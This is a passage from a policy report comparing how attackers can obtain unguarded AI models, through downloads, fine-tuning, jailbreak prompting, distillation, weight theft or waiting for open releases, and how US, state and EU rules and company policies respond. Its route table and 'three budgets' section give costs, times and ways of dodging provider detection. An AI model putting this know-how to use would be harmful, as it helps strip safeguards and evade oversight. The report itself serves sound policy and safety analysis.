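Raschka's method also produces two figures for the same model. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, then grew by a day every day to 93 because no better open model appeared. The 64-day figure measures how long someone had to wait to download a model with that level of ability, while the 93-day figure measures how outdated the best available download has become. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting unreleased or restricted models would make the lag longer.

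The general lag between open and closed models shows no clear sign of disappearing. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

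An attacker who waits for an open model to match a closed one also pays less to use it. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker who waits pays 60% to 98% less for an older level of ability and doesn't have to deceive a provider.

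How much the delay protects people depends on what defenders do with it. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a new ability and criminals being able to use it easily. A six-month buffer is enough to repair known flaws in important software if somebody does the work, but it doesn't help against attacks that open models can already carry out. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

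### The routes side by side

The table compiles researchers' measurements of each route. Empty cells mark quantities that none of the studies measured. The detection entries for download and waiting, and all the entries on revoking access, follow from how the routes work.

| Route | Money | Skill | Time | Ability reached | Chance of detection | Can the provider revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
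| Download | Under $200 | Two lines of instructions, with free software | Minutes for a small model | At least 90% of the original's exam score | Developer can't see use | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | About $50 per job | | 1.5 to 4 hours | Exam scores mostly unchanged | | Yes |
| Prompting | | Expert, for the best-defended subjects | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Close to that of a similar model without safeguards | | Yes |
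| Distillation | | | 14 days to about 3 months of collecting answers | 25% to 71% of the gap to a closed model, in one area of chemistry | | Not the finished copy |
| Theft | $500,000 for one browser flaw | Insider, leading criminal group or state | 1 to 200 days to send out one terabyte | All of the original's | | No |
| Waiting | As for download | As for download | About 2 to 7 months | That of a closed model 2 to 7 months older | Developer can't see use | No |

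These rows don't meet the standards listed above for a fair comparison, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The $200 is Nobel and colleagues' estimate for removing a model's safeguards. It excludes the hardware to run the model, which costs far more for the largest models. Murphy and colleagues' $50 applies to models that customers mostly can no longer fine-tune. The theft times are calculated for a thief who can hide the stolen weights in 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, with and without the checking method proposed by Rinberg and colleagues. The price of a browser flaw covers only one part of one kind of break-in.

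Larger differences between access regimes are meaningful. Hosted fine-tuning and prompting can be as quick and cheap as altering a downloaded model, but the provider can cut off both. Distillation and theft give attackers a model they can keep, but take much more time or skill. Only a download is quick, cheap and permanent, and attackers can get one by waiting for an open-weight release. Success rates don't reflect these differences, because they are similar for an altered GPT-4o and an altered Llama.

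The most damaging gap in the table is the detection column, which is blank for every route on which a provider could notice the attacker. Anthropic's quick bans of some distillers and RAND's remarks on undetected intruders are partial evidence, but neither gives a detection rate, because nobody can count the attackers who went unnoticed. For fine-tuning and prompting, a provider could measure the rate by letting outside testers misuse a set of accounts and recording how long each one lasted. If most accounts stay open for months, the "Yes" in the last column means very little in practice.

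### Three budgets

The budget formula gives the most capable unguarded model that an attacker can afford. Measuring capability in months behind the best public closed model, instead of on an invented scale, lets us use some real figures. The budgets below are still assumptions, and the results are rough.

A hobbyist with $200, a good home computer and no special training can download, for free, a model that someone else has already altered to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, the hobbyist is at most about 12 months behind. Paying for access to a large altered model on someone else's hardware could cut this lag to between two and seven months. The hobbyist could also afford a $50 fine-tuning job, but would need harmful training data and the skill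 to get it past the provider's screening, and the resulting model would probably be no better than the largest free ones. Prompting a closed model works when a jailbreak is circulating, but probably doesn't against a system that takes an expert 7 hours to break. Withholding weights protects well against this person, but each new open-weight release weakens that protection.

A criminal group with $100,000 and a few specialists can rent machines that run the largest open-weight models. Lee and Barry estimate that these models are about six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If Ament and colleagues' price held for other software, which they did not test, the money would pay for about a hundred working attacks. A closed model without safeguards would gain the group at most those six or seven months. The group could pay experts to develop a jailbreak, but an operation lasting months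 would need repeated jailbreaks and would leave records with the provider. Such a group would sensibly do most of the work on an open model and use a closed one only for steps the open model can't manage, in requests that look harmless. If providers got much better at linking such requests, the group would lose only those few months of advantage.

Budget hardly limits a state. Theft would put it level with the best public closed models, or ahead of them if it also took unreleased models. Whether the theft succeeds depends on the developer's security, and a company at or just below SL3, where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly stand, can't count on stopping it. A state whose theft fails can still distil, and one that does neither can download the same models as the criminals. Stealing a released model therefore gives the state a lead of a few months over what it could have had for free. An intelligence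 service that wants to find software flaws before its rivals repair them might accept the risk of theft for that lead, modest as it may seem.

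## What laws and access policies treat as the dividing line

A rule about dangerous AI models could depend on whether a model's weights are public, what the model can do, or how easily outsiders can alter it. Most laws and policies use the first two. Anyone can check whether a model's weights are online, and regulators can estimate its abilities from tests or from the computing used to train it. Very few laws or policies base a duty on how easily someone could remove the safeguards, although that matters most to an attacker.

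### Federal policy in the United States

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on open weights in July 2024. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered restricting the publication of powerful models' weights, monitoring the models and preparing to act, or simply promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect evidence of risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) limited this advice to the systems then available. NTIA did not specify how capable models would have to become for its advice to change.

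Six months later the Commerce Department did restrict weights, but only closed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have been the first US export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Officials would normally approve exports to 18 allies and partners and refuse them elsewhere. Published weights needed no licence, because US export law does not cover published technology.

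The limit also rose with the best open model:

*Licence threshold* = 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or the number used to train the most advanced published model, whichever is higher

If someone had released an open model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer have needed a licence. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, with open models as the baseline. But the rule was based on training compute rather than ability, and distillation can produce a capable model with much less compute. Open models could therefore have matched the abilities of closed ones without raising the threshold.

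The bureau justified the control by citing the harm that advanced models could do, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or supporting cyberattacks. A published model with the same abilities poses the same dangers. Yet a developer would have needed permission to send its weights to a company in Brazil but not to publish them.

The rule also covered modified open models, but only if the modification took more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model had needed, whichever was higher. Removing refusals takes far less. Even training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from scratch took only 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the usual precision. The total is at most about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the lowest possible threshold for a modification.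 The rule therefore could not cover someone who only removed an open model's safeguards.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it, saying it would have stifled innovation. Steptoe reported that the Commerce Department would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The announcement was only a press release, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

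The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) encourages open-source and open-weight AI and lets each developer decide whether to publish. FedScoop quoted the plan's reasoning that open models have "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards in business and research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

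On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of China's open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, supplied documents and briefings. The chairmen argue that Chinese models will be harder to remove than Huawei's telephone equipment was, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a "bill of materials" listing the AI in a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical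 infrastructure.

The chairmen write that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (Z.ai) for "a few thousand dollars in compute". This figure is useful because most experiments priced the attack on much smaller models, but it is an estimate in a foreword, not an experimental result. The cost is also too low to stop a criminal group. The chairmen also warn against still assuming that Chinese models are six months behind, but their own example is a gap of five months, so the change is smaller than the warning suggests.

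The chairmen's proposed bar depends on a model's country of origin. It may reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little about misuse. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on using such models in federal contracts would not affect an attacker like that.

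### Limits on releases in 2026

The US government's most direct interventions in 2026 concerned closed models. After the June order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company reached an understanding with the Commerce Department. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. *AISN #77* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess its abilities, then released it to the public on July 9.

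In both cases the government was concerned about what the models could do, but its method worked because the companies still held the weights. Officials can ask an open-weight developer to delay publication, and Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3, but an order issued after publication achieves very little.

The White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier models, but the Center for AI Safety reported that the White House would not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether open and closed models face the same tests, or whether the tests include attempts to remove safeguards.

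The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes two bills that show how a rule can affect open models without singling them out. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle or fully shut down covered systems. A closed provider can do that, but an open-weight developer can shut down only the copies it runs itself. If the bill covered downloaded copies, it would in effect forbid publishing the weights.

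### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the AI research organisation METR, quotes the law's requirement that the framework describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The companies themselves decide how capable a model must be before stronger protections apply.

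The framework must also describe how the developer secures "unreleased" weights against theft and unauthorised changes. This duty makes no sense for weights that anyone can download, so this is one place where openness matters. SB 53 does not prescribe a level of security, so a company at RAND's SL2 could comply if it described its practices accurately and followed them.

The law requires developers to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly would probably cause no injury that anyone could trace to the theft. The developer could then keep the theft secret, and the public would still have almost no evidence of how often such thefts happen.

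New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the California law, it applies to the largest developers, uses training compute to determine which models are covered, and requires a safety framework that addresses cybersecurity. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Neither law forbids publishing weights or bases duties on how well the developer's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

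### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

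The EU AI Act's exemption for open models ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public. The EU therefore treats openness as the dividing line for ordinary models, but for the most powerful ones it uses capability, roughly measured by training computation.

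Whether a model counts as open depends partly on its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it makes very large users negotiate separate terms, and the House committees report that some Chinese developers have begun using such licences. A developer could lose the exemption by using one, even though the weights would be just as easy to download and alter.

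Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to sort models into risk tiers defined by capability. It also asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This provision is the closest that any of the official documents comes to a rule based on how easily safeguards can be removed, and it applies to closed models with a fine-tuning service as well as to downloadable ones. But the Code doesn't set a test for robustness, and *TamperBench* suggests that an open-weight developer would struggle to pass a demanding one.

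The Code's duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sound because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is free to download. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking and no further behind in anything else, this exemption would let a signatory stop meeting the Code's security standard for a closed model about half a year after releasing it. Most companies would presumably keep protecting the model for commercial reasons.

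Once a model is out, other people can change it, and the Commission's guidelines deal with this by counting computing. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computing. Removing safeguards falls far below this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens of training, after an original run of 550 billion:

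300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

The computing per token was about the same in both, so one of the longest published attacks used roughly one six-hundredth of the computing that would make the attacker a provider. Abliteration uses even less. A person who publishes an altered model may break other laws, but this rule doesn't make them responsible for its safety. The one-third threshold was a sensible way to spare small businesses that customise models, but the amount of computing used is a poor test of whether a change is dangerous.

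### Company policies and vetted users

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, which are voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver included protection for model weights. The companies generally promise to defend a model's weights against more sophisticated thieves as its abilities grow.

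The thresholds use different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a beginner meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools of 2021. Google's biological threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A rival's open release could therefore keep a Meta model below Meta's threshold, because the model would no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe, but it would not change OpenAI's or Google's results.

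These policies address fine-tuning mostly through testing. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR reviewed assumes that jailbreaks and weight theft are possible. It calls for testing models without their safety training and allowing for the fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could do. Such tests measure what a model could do without its safeguards, but not how hard those safeguards are to remove. OpenAI took a similar approach in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, whose weights it was about to release.

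A company can publish a policy without publishing its assessments under that policy. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models with open weights but published no assessment of them under its own framework, which doesn't commit Meta to publishing one.

Several companies now also distinguish between customers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models so that they can find and fix security flaws, while keeping the weights itself. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies users' identities and gives approved users more freedom to do security work. The dividing line in these programmes is the user's identity, so a security firm may get an answer to a request that would be refused if it came from a ransomware gang.

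This works only while the provider runs the model. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could also offer "controlled download" to approved users, but Meta's LLaMA leaked that way. Vetted access also doesn't require a fine-tuning service, so OpenAI can close its fine-tuning service while giving selected customers a less restricted model. This is better for a provider worried about misuse because the provider decides which restrictions to lift, whereas a customer who fine-tunes a model may remove others as well, on purpose or by accident.

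### The case for restricting the most capable releases

Open weights became a political fight in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading US models. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. It also pointed out that companies with closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

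The best argument for restriction is that publishing weights is the only release decision nobody can reverse. If a government wrongly delays a model, people lose some months of use, whereas a dangerous model it wrongly allows stays available for good. Mallaby, in *The OpenAI Shock*, compares open weights with early aviation, when pilots enjoyed flying without air-traffic control. He accepts that open models are cheap and easy to customise, but thinks people have to give up some convenience for safety.

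The argument is stronger for biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in a statement for the company that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. With hacking, by contrast, a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days.

Amodei, however, does not want a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he was replying to accusations that the company was protecting its business. He argued that banning US companies from using open models would be pointless against misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The same objection applies to the House chairmen's proposals. Amodei instead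 favours mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, without assuming that either kind is more dangerous.

Whether mandatory testing is neutral between open and closed models depends on the test. Testing both with their safeguards on would make open models look safer than they are, because users can remove those safeguards. Testing both without safeguards would give an open model and an equally capable closed one the same score, even though the closed model's provider could still filter its answers. A fair test would include the protections likely to remain in each case. An open model might then fail where a similar closed model passed, and for some developers mandatory testing would amount to a restriction on publishing.

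Any such rule also needs foreign cooperation. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks is possible for biological weapons because they threaten China too. Without an agreement, a US rule would stop American releases while people went on downloading Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, instead wants the US to make safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't leave open models to China.

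### The case for keeping weights open

On July 24, a group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. OpenAI also signed, two days after Axios reported the company's warnings about open models. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but does not deny the danger, so OpenAI's two positions are compatible.

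The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see. They want protections tied to demonstrated harm, and laws against unlawful copying that don't restrict ordinary distillation. Many have a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and the Center for AI Safety notes that several signatories use Chinese open models.

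The argument about defenders is weaker now that programmes such as Glasswing give some of them strong models without publishing the weights. But those programmes reach only the organisations a provider selects, and they depend on the provider staying online. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off defenders too, which supports the letter's warning about single points of failure. The shutdown would not have affected a hospital or bank that had built its defences on a downloaded model.

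Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence is mixed. Researchers needed open weights for nearly all tampering experiments, and data filtering came out of that work. But attackers can use each open model immediately, while a better defence can protect only models trained later.

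The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that rules should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness. It considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but thinks that restricting access could favour large companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* goes further in supporting openness by proposing a legal safe harbour for open weights.

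Regulating use, as existing laws against hacking do, deters only people who expect to be caught. When someone runs an altered model at home, investigators can find evidence only in what the person does with it. That may be enough for fraud or abusive images, because these crimes are common and each one does limited harm. But a biological attack could kill a great many people before anyone was prosecuted, so punishing misuse can't be the main protection against one.

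### Making duties depend on tamperability

A rule could instead depend on what an attacker can get from a model and how easily. Of the published proposals, the framework by Tse and colleagues comes closest to this. It divides models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may freely publish a green-zone model only if the risk stays acceptable for "uncensored" versions that others might make. The developer limits a yellow-zone model to vetted users or keeps it behind an API, and postpones releasing a red-zone model. The choice of zone depends heavily on whether safety training will survive further training, because nothing else protects the model after publication.

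Tse and colleagues would also have developers estimate a "safety gap" before training begins:

*Safety gap* = dangerous ability without safeguards − dangerous ability with safeguards

A published model may look harmless while an altered version is dangerous, as happened in one of OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. Some evidence suggests that this gap widens as models get larger. A developer that finds a wide gap early can plan for a smaller model, stronger filtering of the training data or a restricted release while those changes are still easy to make.

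The advantage of a rule based on tamperability is that it treats models alike if an attacker can alter them equally easily. In early 2025, a rule based on openness would have treated GPT-4o and Llama differently, although fine-tuning removed the refusals of both. A tamperability rule would have required OpenAI to show that its screening and filters withstood tampering. It would also reward developers for building lasting safeguards, which neither a ban on open weights nor a blanket exemption does.

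Tamperability is hard to measure. A safeguard that withstands every attack in a test may fail against one the test didn't include, as SEAM did when Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations can make defences look more durable than they are, and recommend reporting a wider margin of uncertainty for open models. Results can also go out of date, because distilling a newer closed model into an open one can make the open model more dangerous.

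For now, such a test would also give nearly the same result for every ordinary open-weight model, because attackers can cheaply remove refusals from all of them. The rule would then distinguish these models only by what they can do once altered, so it would work like a capability limit on open releases. It would make a practical difference mainly for closed models with fine-tuning services and for open models whose developers had filtered the training data.

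The second group could be important because filtering has worked best in biology, where Amodei's case for restriction is also strongest. A developer would have a good claim to publish its weights if it could show that its model lacked dangerous biological knowledge and that an attacker would need a lot of money and expert help to restore that knowledge. No one has yet shown this for a leading model. Filtering may not work at all for hacking, so regulators would still have to decide how capable a model can be before its developer must keep the weights closed.

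### The documents compared

The table shows what the duties, exemptions or limits in each document or programme depend on. "By computing" marks those that use the amount of training as a rough measure of a model's ability.

| Document or programme | Whether weights are public | What the model can do | How easily outsiders can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 (advice) | Yes: no restriction for now | Possible grounds for later limits | No |
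| US export rule, January 2025 (not enforced) | Yes: published weights exempt | By computing | No: counts only very large modifications |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 (policy statement) | Yes: encourages openness | No | No |
| House chairmen's report, 2026 (recommendations) | Partly: mainly Chinese origin | Cited as a danger | Cited as a danger |
| US release limits, 2026 (order and request) | Relied on closed weights | Yes | No |
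| California's SB 53 (in force) | Only for securing weights | By computing | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No general exemption | By computing | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, below systemic risk | By computing or designation | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Ends the duty to secure weights | Yes | Yes, but with no set test |
| Frontier safety policies (voluntary) | Not usually the trigger | Yes | In some companies' tests |
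| Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber | Rely on closed weights | Yes, with access by identity | No |
| Tse and colleagues' framework (voluntary) | Yes: stricter thresholds | Yes | Yes |
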